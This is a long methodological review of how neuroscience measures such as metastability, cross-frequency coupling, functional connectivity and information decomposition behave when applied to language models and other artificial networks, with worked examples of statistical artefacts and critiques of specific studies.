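Z-scoring makes small differences look large, because it expresses them relative to the variation between trials. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this and recommend reporting the spread of each component. They also attribute the low index under repetition mainly to reduced metastability. But pruning gave the same rounded M, 0.039, with an index 0.74 higher, so most of the gap between the two conditions probably comes from the Hurst exponent.

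They compare repetitive text with hypersynchronous brain activity, in which phase relationships are rigid. But rigid relationships should bring M close to zero, as in their simulated seizure, and 0.039 is only about 5% below the level for independent phases.

### Do the published tests agree with the table?

Ugail and Howard used a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ more than expected from the variation within the groups. They reported F = 3.75 (p = 0.008), with condition explaining 18% of the variance in the index, but the averages and standard errors in their table imply F ≈ 22.6 and 56% of the variance.

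Comparisons between pairs of conditions have the same problem. For structured reasoning against repetition, the paper reports t = 2.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the table implies t ≈ 7.9. For structured reasoning against high-temperature sampling, the paper reports t = 4.98, but the table implies t ≈ 6.1. Of the four comparisons with structured reasoning, only the one against high-temperature sampling remained significant after correction.

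The spread of individual trials is roughly consistent with the standard errors in four of the five conditions, so the discrepancy more likely comes from the test statistics. But a few extreme trials could also affect the tests without changing the interquartile ranges that the paper reports, so confirming the source requires the trial-level data.

### Damage that the recordings could not see

Ugail and Howard pruned attention heads in layers 20 to 23 but recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. GPT-2 runs its layers in order, so the recorded activations depend only on the text so far and on weights that the pruning left unchanged. Pruning could affect those activations only by changing which words the model generated, since those words then became its input.

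Given the same saved text, the intact and pruned models would have identical activations in the recorded layers, and therefore the same Hurst exponents, M and composite index.

Ugail and Howard discuss part of this problem. When they used only layers 1 and 4, the pruned model scored 0.444 and the intact one 0.196. They warn against interpreting the higher score as an improvement in early computation and suggest that the altered text caused it. They recommend that future work record from the damaged layers and control for the distribution of output tokens.

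The same explanation undermines their main interpretation of the pruned condition, which is that long-range correlations survived the damage while flexible coordination suffered, as they say happens in patients in minimally conscious states. The Hurst exponent of 0.722, almost the same as in the intact model, comes from layers that were never damaged.

The other conditions also produced different text. Ugail and Howard say that vocabulary, the unpredictability of the output and repeated tokens, among other factors, may have affected the index, and that this limits any conclusion about reasoning itself. Other limits they mention are the short recordings, the random choice of channels and a frequency band selected without a principled link to how transformers work.

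### Four layers of a vision network

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to image classifiers during training. They trained nine combinations of network and dataset once each, for 25 to 58 epochs (passes through the training data). After every epoch, they averaged the activations at each of four depths, which gave four series with one value per epoch. They applied the Hilbert transform to these series and computed R across the four phases.

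The average M was between 0.044 and 0.104, compared with about 0.22 for four independent phases (the large-N formula gives 0.23). These low values do not show unusually stable coordination. Average activations often drift slowly as a network trains, and La Quang and colleagues describe no band-pass filter that would remove such drifts. The phases of four slow curves change slowly, so R may barely change during a short run even if the curves are unrelated. M at each epoch is also calculated only from the epochs so far, so the reported average includes early values of M based on few values of R. Four simulated random walks of the same length, put through the whole procedure, would therefore give a better baseline than the formula.

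La Quang and colleagues sort the networks into four states, including one they call "Metastable High-Integration". Two of the three networks in this state, MobileNetV2 and a pretrained vision transformer, have the lowest M of all nine. The name reflects a high score for the Hurst exponent and persistent changes in the composite index, so the name does not mean that synchrony between layers varied more than in other networks.

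The paper's most practical proposal is to use the volatility of the composite index as an early sign that training is about to level off. In DenseNet-121, this volatility, measured as the index's standard deviation over five epochs, fell below a threshold at epoch 15, about seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. But half the index is a running standard deviation, and the change from each new epoch shrinks roughly as 1/t. That alone would reduce volatility by a factor of 4.8 between epochs 5 and 24, close to the reported fall from 0.89 to 0.20, a factor of about 4.5.

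In ResNet-50, volatility kept rising and falling rather than declining steadily. A running average alone cannot explain this, so the Hurst exponent or real changes in training must also contribute. La Quang and colleagues present the signal as a hypothesis and call for a new study with several runs per network, a threshold fixed beforehand and a comparison with ordinary stopping rules. Computing M over a sliding window of fixed length would also help, because its volatility would then have no built-in tendency to fall.

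## When is coupling between fast and slow components an artefact?

Cross-frequency coupling relates two frequency bands, often within a single unit, whereas measures of synchrony compare units within one band. In phase-amplitude coupling, the strength of a fast component depends on the phase of a slow one. In phase-phase coupling, several fast cycles fit into each slow cycle, always in the same position. Many neuroscientists think such coupling lets slow rhythms, which involve large populations of neurons, coordinate faster local activity. But the standard measures also respond to isolated spikes, lopsided waves and even filtered white noise.

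### Computing the modulation index

The most common measure of phase-amplitude coupling is the modulation index, developed by the neuroscientist Adriano Tort and colleagues. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, a study of the hippocampus and frontal cortex, sets out the calculation:

1. Filter the recording twice, once around the slow frequency and once around the fast one.
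2. Use the Hilbert transform to get the phase of the slow component and the amplitude of the fast component at every sample.
3. Divide the slow cycle into 18 bins of 20° and average the fast amplitude within each bin.
4. Divide each average by the sum of all 18, which gives shares P_j that add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy H = −Σ P_j log P_j, which is highest when all the shares are equal.

With N bins, the highest possible entropy is log N, and the modulation index is

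MI = (log N − H) / log N

*Untangling cross-regional cross-frequency coupling in dynamic neural oscillations* explains that the numerator is the Kullback-Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The index is 0 if the fast amplitude is the same at every slow phase, and 1 if all of it falls into one phase bin.

Suppose again that a fast wave's amplitude varies smoothly as 2 + cos φ, from 3 at each peak of a slow wave to 1 at each trough. Each of the 18 phase bins then has a share of the amplitude ranging from about 0.083 at the peak to 0.028 at the trough. The entropy of these shares is 2.826, against a maximum of log 18 = 2.890, so the index is about 0.022. Even a threefold change in amplitude gives an index close to zero, so a small artefact can easily produce a higher index than real coupling does.

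Neuroscientists identified the main causes of false coupling in brain recordings and simulations. No study appears to have tested these causes on a language model's activations, so we can only infer that they apply to token series.

### Sharp edges

A single spike has power at every frequency, so filtering for the slow component produces a short wave that peaks at the spike, and filtering for the fast component produces a short burst at the same moment. The burst therefore always occurs at the peak of the slow wave, which the modulation index measures as coupling.

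In *Untangling cross-frequency coupling in neuroscience*, Aru et al. (2014) found coupling in a signal built from prime numbers. They made a series of 30,000 samples with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else, treated it as 30 seconds of recording, and smoothed each spike over a few milliseconds. The phase at 4–8 Hz was strongly coupled to the amplitude at higher frequencies, although nothing in the series oscillates.

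In a language model, the spikes could come from delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Suppose a full stop occurs every ten tokens, and a unit has an extreme activation at each one and a constant activation in between. Its spectrum has equally strong components at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cycles per token. A filter that passes 0.15 to 0.45 cycles per token keeps the last three, which add up to a fast wave that is three times as strong at each full stop as halfway to the next. This is the same ratio as in the worked example, but here it comes from a single recurring spike.

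There is some evidence that delimiters affect many parts of a transformer at once. *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (2026) measured how consistently attention at different token positions varied together when the input was Shakespeare's plays. At roughly the scale of words, the values were highest at punctuation, speakers' names and the beginnings of verse lines. But the paper did not measure phase-amplitude coupling.

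### Waves that are not sines

Any repeating wave that is not a perfect sine has harmonics. Jensen, Spaak and Park (2016), in *Discriminating Valid from Spurious Indices of Phase-Amplitude Coupling*, passed a 10 Hz sine through a steep S-shaped function, which turned it into a series of rounded pulses. The pulses had harmonics at 20 Hz, 30 Hz and so on, and they found coupling between these harmonics and the original 10 Hz rhythm. Similar distortions could arise in the brain if activity builds up gradually and then drops, or if neurons reach a maximum firing rate.

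Aru and colleagues give another example, the Van der Pol oscillator:

x″ − μ(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0

With μ = 3, this equation describes a single oscillator that alternates between slow and rapid change. The rapid changes contain more high-frequency power, so the standard analysis finds that the slow phase controls a fast rhythm, even though the oscillator has no separate fast process.

The problem is hard to avoid by choosing a different filter. To detect modulation by a slow wave of frequency f, the fast filter has to be at least 2f wide. But the slow wave's harmonics are only f apart, so any such filter whose range they cover will contain at least two of them. Neighbouring harmonics move in and out of phase once per slow cycle, so their combined amplitude rises and falls with the phase of the slow wave.

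Harmonics are likely to cause more spurious coupling in token sequences than in brain recordings. A rat's 8 Hz theta rhythm first reaches the slow gamma range of 30–50 Hz at its fourth harmonic, 32 Hz, and higher harmonics are usually weaker. A rhythm of 0.1 cycles per token has only three higher harmonics below the Nyquist limit of 0.5, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a sawtooth, the component at 0.2 is about half as strong as the one at 0.1.

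Neural networks also create harmonics by design, because each MLP unit applies a curved function to its input. Suppose the input is the sum of an independent slow wave s and fast wave F, and the unit outputs x + εx², where ε is small. The output then contains

F + 2εsF = F(1 + 2εs)

so the strength of the fast wave depends on the slow one. This modulation is real, but a unit with random weights could produce it too. Aru and colleagues found the same effect in atmospheric noise, which showed coupling after they squared it.

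### Common drive and changing statistics

An event can also affect the slow and fast components separately. Aru and colleagues shone flashes of light at random times into a turtle's eye while recording from the retina. Each flash reset the phase of slow activity and increased power at 80–200 Hz, so the recording showed strong phase-amplitude coupling.

To find the source, they measured how precisely the peaks of fast activity followed the flashes and the slow phase. The timing of the peaks varied by 71 milliseconds relative to the flash, which was less than it varied relative to any slow component. This suggests that the flashes drove both the fast and slow components. Recordings from the human visual cortex gave a similar result for a range of slow frequencies.

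This test is limited in most brain areas because researchers do not know exactly when input arrives, but in a language model they know the position of every token. They could measure whether fast bursts follow full stops, names or line breaks more closely than they follow the slow phase. They could also move the delimiters and check whether the bursts move with them.

Common drive is a special case of non-stationarity, and slower changes in a series can also create false coupling. A unit's activation might be high and variable inside quotations but low and steady elsewhere. Each quotation would then raise the slow component and the fast amplitude together, even with no spike at its edges. A text that alternates between prose and code, or between questions and answers, could have the same effect.

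Scrambling the phases of a series produces stationary surrogate data, so a significant difference between the original and its surrogates may only show that the original was non-stationary. Aru and colleagues prefer to cut the phase or amplitude series once at a random point and swap the two pieces, which preserves much more of the series' structure. Only three of the 22 papers they reviewed from leading journals discussed non-stationary input as a possible cause of their results.

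### Filters that are too narrow

A narrow filter usually hides real coupling instead of creating false coupling, but it can still make the overall pattern misleading. The reason is clear from the worked example, in which the modulated wave is a sum of three steady waves:

(2 + cos 2πft) cos 2πgt = 2 cos 2πgt + ½ cos 2π(g − f)t + ½ cos 2π(g + f)t

Here f is the slow frequency and g is the fast one. The components at g − f and g + f are called sidebands. A filter that keeps only g returns a wave with a constant amplitude of 2, so the modulation disappears.

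Aru and colleagues point out that a 14 Hz-wide filter centred on 40 Hz can show modulation by a 6 Hz rhythm but not by a 20 Hz one. Many studies scan a grid of slow and fast frequencies with a fixed filter width, so their maps will favour slow modulating rhythms regardless of which rhythms modulate activity in the brain. Only three of the 22 papers in the review justified their choice of bands.

The token axis leaves little room for a sufficiently wide filter. Ugail and Howard used a slow band of 0.05–0.15 cycles per token for synchrony. With that band, the lower sideband of the fast wave has to stay above 0.15 and the upper one below 0.5. The fast wave can meet both conditions at every slow frequency in the band only if it is between 0.30 and 0.35 cycles per token. A detailed map of many frequency pairs would therefore mostly repeat the same coupling, or the same artefact.

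### What 256 tokens can show

A series of 256 tokens contains about 25 cycles of a slow component with a ten-token period. Dividing the 256 samples among 18 phase bins leaves about 14 per bin. Averages of 14 samples differ by chance, and any difference between bins makes the modulation index positive, even without coupling.

For filtered noise, the standard deviation of the amplitude is about 52% of its mean. With 14 independent samples per bin, the expected index is therefore about 0.003, even though the true value is zero. Real coupling that made the fast amplitude vary by 19% above and below its average would give about the same index. At 2,560 tokens, the expected index for noise would fall to about 0.0003.

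Filters and the Hilbert transform are also unreliable near the ends of a series. Aru and colleagues recommend discarding at least a few slow cycles at each end. Dropping three cycles from each end would leave 196 tokens, or 11 per bin.

A less common problem arises if the rhythm is exactly regular. A ten-token cycle advances by 36° per token, so it has only ten distinct phases and leaves eight of the 18 bins empty. If the software counts an empty bin as zero amplitude, the index will be about 0.20 even when the fast amplitude is constant, nine times the value in the worked example. Neuroscientists rarely have this problem, because an 8 Hz brain rhythm sampled 1,000 times a second has 125 samples per cycle. For tokens, five wider bins would solve the problem.

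Ugail and Howard left phase-amplitude coupling out of their index for GPT-2-medium because their estimates of it varied too much at 256 tokens.

### Phase-phase coupling in white noise

Phase-phase coupling uses a different calculation. Since an 8 Hz wave completes one cycle in the time that a 40 Hz wave completes five, multiplying its phase by five makes the two comparable. In general, the researcher computes

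Δφ = n φ_fast − m φ_slow

at each sample and, as with ordinary synchrony, uses the length R of the average arrow to measure how constant this difference is.

Several studies had reported phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. The finding supported an influential theory in which each gamma cycle holds one item in memory and each theta cycle holds the whole list. *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* (Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort, 2016) tested the coupling measure on white noise, which has no such coupling.

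They filtered the noise into a theta band of 4–12 Hz and three gamma bands, then computed R with n = 1 and m from 1 to 25. Every gamma band produced a clear peak:

| Gamma band | Values of m with the highest R |
|---|---|
| 30–50 Hz | 4–6 |
| 50–90 Hz | 7–11 |
| 90–150 Hz | 12–20 |

These values are close to the ratios between the centres of the bands (5, 8.75 and 15), so the filters alone determine where the peaks appear. A narrow filter makes noise resemble a sine wave for a while, and two sine waves at 8 and 40 Hz keep a constant relationship at m = 5. Over longer periods, the frequencies of the filtered noise drift and the relationship breaks down. In 2,100 simulations at each length, R was therefore much lower for ten-second stretches of noise than for one-second stretches. When Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort sampled the filtered phases only every 50 milliseconds, which is longer than a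 gamma cycle, the peak disappeared.

A suitable comparison with surrogates should have rejected these peaks, but some common procedures did not. One procedure shifts the gamma phases by a random time of up to 200 milliseconds, repeats this many times, and pools all the phase differences before computing a single R. Pooling ten one-second surrogates is equivalent to analyzing one ten-second surrogate, which has a lower R because it is longer. The original one-second series then looks significantly coupled, even if it is white noise. Shuffling individual gamma phases caused the same error, because it destroyed the smoothness that the filter created.

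The false positives disappeared when each surrogate was as long as the original and kept its phases in order, and R was computed separately for each surrogate. Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort then applied this test to recordings from seven rats and found that, in stretches of up to 100 seconds, theta-gamma coupling was no stronger than in the surrogates. The result was the same in three more rats from another laboratory, in other layers of the hippocampus and in short bursts of strong gamma.

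With 1,200 seconds of data, R was about 0.03 in the rats and 0.005 in white noise, and the rats' R differed significantly from that of surrogates taken from random times. Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort attribute this to theta's harmonics, although they do not rule out weak coupling. In their simulations, a theta sawtooth with a varying period and no gamma rhythm also gave a significant result. Same-length surrogates therefore correct for short recordings but not for harmonics.

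A series of 256 tokens contains only about as many slow cycles as three seconds of theta. Any phase-phase analysis of a series that short can be expected to show a peak at the ratio of its two filter frequencies.

Coupling can still be significant when tested against the stricter surrogates. *Organization of prefrontal network activity by respiration-related oscillations* used them in 12 mice and found that two cycles of hippocampal theta tended to accompany one cycle of a breathing-related rhythm in the prefrontal cortex (p = 0.023). A harmonic of the breathing rhythm would also produce a 2:1 ratio, so this is only moderate evidence that two rhythms interact.

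### When is coupling believable?

Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort do not criticise phase-amplitude coupling in the hippocampus, which they accept as well established. Jensen and colleagues also defend it, even though theta is clearly not a sine wave. They cite rat recordings in which gamma waves are visible without filtering and neurons tend to fire at particular gamma phases. This is strong evidence that the gamma activity is more than a harmonic of theta, because it links gamma to neuronal firing, which is measured separately.

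Jensen and colleagues describe two other cases that harmonics do not easily explain. In the visual cortex of monkeys, the phase of alpha in deep layers predicted gamma amplitude in superficial layers better than it predicted gamma in its own layer, but harmonics of the alpha wave should be strongest in the same layer as the wave itself. In a human memory experiment, coupling between alpha and gamma was stronger when alpha was weaker, whereas the harmonics of a wave normally grow with it.

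In a language model, a researcher could make both comparisons, by taking the slow phase from one layer and the fast amplitude from another, and by checking whether coupling rises as slow power falls. The comparison between layers would be less convincing than in the brain, because the residual stream carries the same values, including any spikes, from layer to layer. Aru and colleagues note that even two separate sources can appear coupled if a common input drives both.

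Changes in power are a further problem when comparing two conditions. If a slow rhythm is weak, noise makes its phase harder to estimate and measured coupling falls, even if the true coupling is the same. Nadalin, Martinet and colleagues, in *A statistical framework to assess cross-frequency coupling*, address this with a regression model. In its simplest form, the model predicts the average fast amplitude μ from the slow phase:

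log μ = f(φ_slow)

where f is a flexible smooth curve. A fuller version adds the slow amplitude as a predictor, so the researcher can ask how much the phase contributes once the model accounts for amplitude.

In simulations, the resulting measure still depended on slow amplitude, though less than the modulation index did. The paper's reviewers therefore warned against fitting separate models to two conditions and comparing the results. A single model with terms for each condition better separates a change in coupling from a change in amplitude. The reviewers also pointed out that the method can't distinguish coupling from the harmonics of a non-sinusoidal wave. One of the paper's examples, a human seizure, consisted of the kind of sharp spikes that cause this problem.

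For a language model, the same regression could include the positions of delimiters, word starts and other events in the text. If the slow phase no longer helped predict the fast amplitude, those events would be enough to explain the coupling.

### A careful search that found nothing

*No Evidence of Phase-Amplitude Coupling in Auditory Steady-State Responses* (Mockevičius and Griškova-Bulanova, 2026) shows how an analysis can deal with many of these problems at once. When people hear 40 clicks a second, their EEG develops a 40 Hz rhythm. Three earlier studies had reported that slower brain rhythms modulate the amplitude of such responses.

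Mockevičius and Griškova-Bulanova played two-second trains of clicks to 12 people and compared their EEG with recordings made at rest. They discarded the first half second after each sound began, widened the fast filter to include the sidebands, and used three measures of coupling. For every pair of frequencies, they made 1,000 surrogates by cutting the amplitude series at a random point and swapping the two pieces.

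They first checked that the method could detect coupling in simulated EEG. In one simulation, a 6 Hz rhythm modulated a 40 Hz one. The raw modulation index was higher for slow rhythms of 2–4 Hz (0.016) than for those of 5–8 Hz (0.007), where the real coupling was. This was probably because each 1.5-second window contained just three cycles at 2 Hz, compared with nine at 6 Hz. All three measures peaked clearly at the correct frequency after the surrogates' mean was subtracted and the result was divided by their standard deviation.

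In the real recordings, the same procedure found no significant difference between clicks and rest at any of nine electrodes. The frequencies with the strongest coupling varied from person to person with no consistent pattern.

With 12 people, the study had an 83% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 49% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), so it is good evidence against the large effects reported earlier but weak evidence against smaller ones. Mockevičius and Griškova-Bulanova also note that one of the earlier studies used magnetic recordings, which are more sensitive than EEG.

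### Coupling in artificial networks

No one appears to have published a claim of cross-frequency coupling inside a language model. Some papers use "coupling" for things that don't involve frequencies. For example, Aubry, Meng and colleagues found "transformer block coupling" in many language models, meaning alignment between the main directions in which different layers transform their inputs.

The closest claim comes from *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024), which studied a speech recognition network whose units communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do. The study tested for phase-amplitude coupling within and between layers while the network processed the 64 longest recordings in a standard speech test set, and compared each result with surrogate data made by disrupting the order of the fast amplitudes.

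For each recording, the study tested 10 combinations of layers with 8 combinations of frequency bands, or 80 tests in total. If there were no coupling, testing at the 5% level would produce an average of four false positives per recording. Coupling that appears in different layers and bands for different recordings is therefore weaker evidence than a pattern that recurs in most recordings.

Even a consistent pattern would have two simpler explanations. First, the sharp edges of pulses can produce false coupling even after smoothing, as in Aru and colleagues' prime-number example. Second, speech itself contains theta-gamma coupling, which López-Madrona and colleagues found in 17 languages. Applying the same test to the loudness of the 64 recordings would show how much of the coupling was already in the input.

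## What do measures of connectivity show in a system whose wiring is known?

When activity in two parts of a brain varies together, neuroscientists often infer that one part influences the other. They call such statistical links functional connectivity, and they can rarely check the inference because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. Computer chips and language models have complete wiring diagrams, so they are good systems for testing the inference.

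### Three games on one chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. The Visual6502 team had already photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

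Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would recover any of this organisation.

First, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and another 186 each stopped only one. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition and none is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the last group "Donkey Kong transistors".

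Next, they averaged the switching of transistors within small regions to imitate electrode recordings. Power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and different regions had different rhythms. Many researchers would take such a power law in a brain as a sign of criticality, and such rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate. The chip's rhythms may reflect repeated operations, but they reveal little about how information flows.

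Finally, they used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal X improves predictions of another signal Y. It compares the prediction errors of two models:

G = log(error variance using the past of Y / error variance using the past of X and Y)

Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account. Some of the results matched the chip's design, but others did not:

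| Result | Does it match the design? |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Yes |
| The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic | Yes |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | No, they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | No, it does |

Even a perfect map of these influences would not have shown how the chip adds two numbers.

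### Is a chip too different from a brain?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Brain circuits change with learning, and when some are damaged, others can often compensate. In a brain, Sejnowski argued, the software is the hardware, whereas a chip can run any number of programs on the same hardware.

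Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyze. It has only one type of transistor, behaves deterministically and has far fewer parts. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to expect it to work better on a brain.

This is a good reason to distrust the methods until someone has tested them on a known system, but part of the failure came from the experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that removing a transistor either crashes a game or does nothing, while damage to a brain often changes behaviour subtly. He argues that stimulating small groups of transistors and observing their output would reveal the logic gates and then the adders. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

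Lesions can also mislead in a neural network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled many different combinations of neurons and averaged each neuron's contribution, neuron 0 ranked as the most important.

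Sejnowski's objection is weaker for language models, because their weights stay fixed while they run, like the chip's wiring. But they resemble brains in that training determined what each part does, rather than an engineer.

### Correlation, coherence and direction

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together. Coherence does the same at a single frequency:

C(f) = |S_xy(f)|² / (S_xx(f) S_yy(f))

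S_xx and S_yy are the power spectra of the two series. S_xy is the cross-spectrum, which multiplies the two series' components at frequency f in each segment of the recording and averages the products. If the phase difference changes randomly between segments, the products partly cancel. With one segment nothing can cancel, so the coherence is exactly 1 for any two series. A recording of 256 tokens gives four separate segments of 64. With four segments, the coherence of two unrelated noise series is 0.25 on average and exceeds 0.63 at about 5% of frequencies by chance.

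Neither measure has a direction. Granger causality infers one from the order of events, which can be misleading in a language model. On a fixed text, a late layer cannot influence an early one, because information only moves up through the layers and forward through the tokens. But the late layer's activations contain the model's prediction of the next token, so they help predict the early layer's activations at that token. Granger causality could therefore indicate that the late layer influences the early one, the reverse of the wiring. It could also miss the early layer's influence on the late one at the same token, because it only uses past tokens.

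In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), a public question-and-answer session, Kording said that statisticians who work on functional connectivity know it is not causal, but the experimentalists he had talked to all wanted to interpret it causally.

### Why slow drift makes unrelated series correlate

Udny Yule coined the term "nonsense correlation" in 1926. His example was a correlation between mortality and the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a modern example, Guido Meijer's satirical finding that the activity of 70% of recorded mouse neurons correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

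*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with firing rates that drifted slowly and had no connection to the simulated behaviour. A standard regression test still found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. The test assumes that each trial is independent evidence, but two drifting series have only a few independent rises and falls, which can easily line up by chance.

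Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe this as a loss of effective degrees of freedom. Suppose two independent series each follow x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + noise. The variance of their correlation is then about

(1 + 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 9.5

times as large as for white noise. A recording of 256 tokens is worth only about 27 independent ones, and a standard test at the 5% level would flag roughly half of all unrelated pairs. Random walks are even worse. The correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the recording.

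Cross-validation, which fits a model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest, does not solve the problem because the same drift often affects both parts. When Harris held out random trials, every simulation produced a false positive. Holding out continuous blocks of trials reduced the false positive rate only to 54% for behaviour that switched between two states and 92% for behaviour that drifted.

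Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment. One test checks whether neural activity correlates more strongly with behaviour from the same session than with behaviour from other sessions. The test needs at least five sessions. In a language model, each text can serve as a session, and the model can easily process hundreds. If head A's activity on one text correlates as strongly with head B's activity on a different text as on the same text, the correlation cannot come from communication between the heads. If the correlation is stronger within the same text, the heads may be communicating or may only be responding to the same words.

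### Layers correlate by construction

Layers of a transformer also correlate because the residual stream is a running total. The formula for neighbouring sums, √(k / (k+1)), extends to any two layers j and k, where j is the earlier one. If each update has variance σ², the two sums have variances jσ² and kσ². They share the first j updates, so their covariance is jσ² and their correlation is

jσ² / √(jσ² × kσ²) = √(j/k)

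Even layers as far apart as 16 and 32 correlate at 0.71, although no layer has used information from any other.

This can even produce what looks like a hub. In a 32-layer network of this kind, a layer's average correlation with the other layers rises from 0.29 at layer 1 to a peak of 0.75 at layer 18, then falls to 0.67 at layer 32. A researcher could mistake this peak for a centre of integration.

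Analyzing each layer's update instead of the running total removes this effect. Updates can still correlate because the layers read overlapping information.

### What can statistics add to the wiring?

Asking whether two attention heads in a transformer are connected is rarely interesting, because most pairs are. GPT-2-medium has 384 heads, and in 96% of the 73,536 possible pairs, the heads are in different layers, so the lower one can affect the higher one through the residual stream. A researcher can also compute from the weights how strongly the directions that one head writes to overlap with those that another reads from.

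How much a model uses each connection depends on the text, so it can't be determined from the wiring and weights alone. Researchers can measure it by changing one head's output and recording how the other heads change. Disabling each of the 384 heads in turn takes only 384 runs per text. But single interventions can miss important parts, as neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network showed, and there are far too many combinations of heads to test them all. A statistical measure would be useful if it could predict which groups of heads matter.

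### A synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, make the strongest case so far that a coupling measure from neuroscience can do this. Their measure separates two ways in which a pair of signals can carry information:

- **Redundancy** is information that either signal provides on its own. Two copies of the same coin toss are fully redundant.
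- **Synergy** is information that only the pair provides. If the question is whether two coin tosses differ, one toss is no help, but both together give the answer.

They gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and generated 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, they recorded the norm (length) of each attention head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are feed-forward networks, and the model sends each token to only a few of them.

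They then analyzed every pair of heads with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which starts from the information that the present state of both heads gives about their next state:

I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1))

ΦID splits this total into 16 parts, according to whether the information is redundant, unique to one head or the other, or synergistic before the step and after it. They used the part that is synergistic at both times and the part that is redundant at both times. They averaged each part over all of a head's partners, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

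In the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models, the middle layers were the most synergistic, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. A 2022 study by Andrea Luppi and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with redundancy highest in sensory and motor areas. In Pythia-1B, a model with saved copies from throughout training, the pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually. Those early steps serve as a random-weight control, which many of the claims above lack, and they show that the architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

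To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disabled heads in order of synergy and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on text the intact model had written. In all four models tested, the probabilities changed more than when heads were disabled in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads also reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

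Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet a set criterion. They updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Training the synergistic half gave the best results, about 1.4 standard deviations better than the random half and 5.0 better than the redundant half (Hedges' g, the difference in averages relative to the spread between runs). When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

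With five runs per group, the 95% confidence interval for the first advantage is roughly 0.1 to 2.7, so it could be small. The second is much too large to be chance. Neither figure gives the gain in percentage points, because a small gain can produce a large g if the runs are very similar. Each run's reported score is the best of six checkpoints on MATH, which probably raised the scores of all three groups.

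### Is it synergy?

Riedl and Rosas (2026) give the proponents' view in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Rosas also co-wrote the original study. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. They describe the synergistic core as learned and as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. They also suggest that other researchers have been able to remove middle layers with little loss because many benchmarks don't require a model to combine separate pieces of information.

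Riedl and Rosas also say that researchers who make such claims should show that the synergy does not come from shared cues, autocorrelation or bias in the estimator. They want researchers to compare the synergy with a suitable null model, such as data shuffled in blocks, and to repeat the analysis with a second definition of redundancy. The original study describes none of these checks.

Autocorrelation is a serious concern because it can make independent heads appear synergistic under the analysis's definition of redundancy. According to Riedl and Rosas, the analysis used the minimum mutual information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two heads provide individually. Suppose the norms of two independent heads each follow x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + Gaussian noise. Each head provides 1.2 bits about the pair's next state, all of it about its own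 future, so together they provide 2.4 bits. The rule counts 1.2 bits as redundant, even though the heads predict different things, and the other 1.2 bits then count as synergy.

The full ΦID calculation is even more misleading. For the same two heads, it gives 2.4 bits of information that is synergistic at both times and zero bits that are redundant at both times. If the two heads' signals were white noise, both values would be zero. A head can therefore rank as highly synergistic just because its norm changes smoothly and independently of other heads.

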